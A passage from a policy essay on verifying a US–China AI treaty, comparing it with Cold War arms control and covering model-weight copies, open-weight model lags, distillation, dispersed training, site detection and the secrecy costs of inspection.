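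The burden of an agreement would also fall on different people. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. These companies can lobby against a treaty, and Barnett expects resistance to grow as the economy depends more on AI.

The best way to limit the burden of a treaty is to verify what the chips are doing, so that ordinary services can continue. If neither side trusts the monitoring, each can still disconnect its chips from power and let the other's inspectors confirm it, but this would also end the chips' lawful use. A treaty that required giving up that use might not last.

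An agreement could also demand less. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, considers one under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on capability. Overcounting would then mean more paperwork and inspections for a company, but no loss of computing capacity. Each side would have warning of what the other was doing. Daley acknowledges that this would not appeal to a country that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage, since warning its rival would weaken that advantage.

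Civilian demand for AI is the strongest objection to counting each site as if it were doing everything it could do. SALT II exempted aircraft with certain functional differences, such as a tanker with no bomb bay. A similar exemption would be more valuable for AI, because exempt sites could keep earning money from civilian customers.

### Copies, distillation and open release

When the Soviet Union dismantled a silo, American satellites could photograph the result. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and even a developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about 13 minutes. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model across machines and save versions along the way.

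Copies matter because a leading model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold a one-terabyte model.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones:

| What the comparison measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
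|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| Hacking ability, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

The figures for general ability come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as the open-weight model. Companies may have had stronger private models earlier, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last row comes from AISI, which had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap has not clearly narrowed overall. Epoch AI's list of findings,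 *Open-weight models*, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

On these figures, a treaty that restricted only closed models would keep a new capability from the public for less than a year. The capabilities are already serious. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

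Capability also spreads through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train using 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the level the draft treaty bans. DistilBERT was a small model, so the ratio may not hold for today's largest ones. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said this had shortened development and reduced its cost.

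A treaty could count the original model's training compute towards the distilled model's total, as California's law already counts compute from later fine-tuning. This would close the gap for developers who declare which model they copied from, but not for those who collected a model's answers through false accounts and did not declare it.

Barnett argues that it would be far easier to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards, and the difficulty of deleting models supports this. Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control the chips that could run it, including small clusters.

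The rule that an object counts until its owner has verifiably destroyed it doesn't work for AI models, because they can be copied and destroying one copy doesn't show that no others remain. It still works for chips, since inspectors can watch an owner destroy them.

### Dispersed training and computing at the time of use

SALT relied on launchers that were large, fixed and few. Large AI sites are similar, but a developer may not always need one. Companies and smaller research groups are publishing methods for training a single model across distant clusters that exchange data less often.

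Twenty clusters of sixteen H100s could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days at 40 per cent of top speed, if the slow connections between them caused no delay. They would count as one cluster under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues because they work on the same task, but monitors would first have to find them.

Satellites would be little help. *How to Catch a GPU* traces how the evidence fades as sites get smaller:

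- About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Their cooling towers stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one.
- About 1,000 H100s need only air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals and hotels.
- About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are not much better, because even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a smelter. The survey notes that its detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their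 owners hid them.

Barnett lists several possible responses. A treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the number of chips they may contain. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

A more dependable response is to count chips before they disperse. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Counting at the factory would miss chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

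Developers can also add capability after training by using more computing when the model runs. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before answering. A user can also ask for many answers and keep the best. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The user benefits only if they can recognise a correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that either runs or fails, but harder when it is a scientific theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current thresholds miss this kind of gain because it uses no additional training compute.

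A treaty could also monitor large amounts of computing used to run models, not just to train them. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of computing, only large clusters could produce them, and a treaty would already cover those. This is reasonable for now, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that the computing needed to get a given result from a model will also shrink, so a threshold for use would become outdated just as a threshold for training would.

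Limits on single training runs and exemptions for small sites become less reliable as developers learn to spread out their work. A count of all chips remains more reliable because dispersed training and long reasoning both still need chips.

### What an inspection gives away

Most of these remedies need some access to a rival's laboratories or data centres. Daley's War on the Rocks article applies Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. A government wants enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the first government could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

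Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to distinguish and separate from civilian industry. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed to this.

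Daley places AI between these cases. A large data centre is as easy to find as a silo, but its work is as mixed as a biotechnology plant's. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing, which sites do military work and how a company trains its best models.

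Better monitoring technology may not help, because the AI tools that detect violations can also extract secrets from harmless data. For example, a rival can use them to infer from a laboratory's reports on chip use when it ran experiments. Governments would have to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with tools built ten years later. They might respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance and prompt the other side to ask for more access.

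Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question and as little else as possible, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. START I had a simple version of this, with covers over the reentry vehicles and a yes-or-no report from the inspectors. The AI equivalent might be a chip that uses cryptography to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold without revealing the code or data.

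Even the covers caused difficulties, and cryptographic methods are at an early stage. Researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but in Daley's view no one has proven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would not stop intelligence agencies from combining its output with satellite images and other sources.

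Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. An AI agreement could similarly leave out whatever neither side will let the other inspect, though this would leave a gap that both sides know about.

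Some useful measures need no access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven bans on concealment, all in agreements between two parties. The United States and China could likewise agree not to hide cooling equipment or power lines at large data centres. Leaving these visible would reveal little about the work inside.

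Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to counting actual training, which would depend on inspections, as New START's count of actual warheads did. It is a much smaller obstacle to counting buildings from satellite images or assigning a fixed value to each type of chip, because neither requires an inspector to know what the chips are doing.
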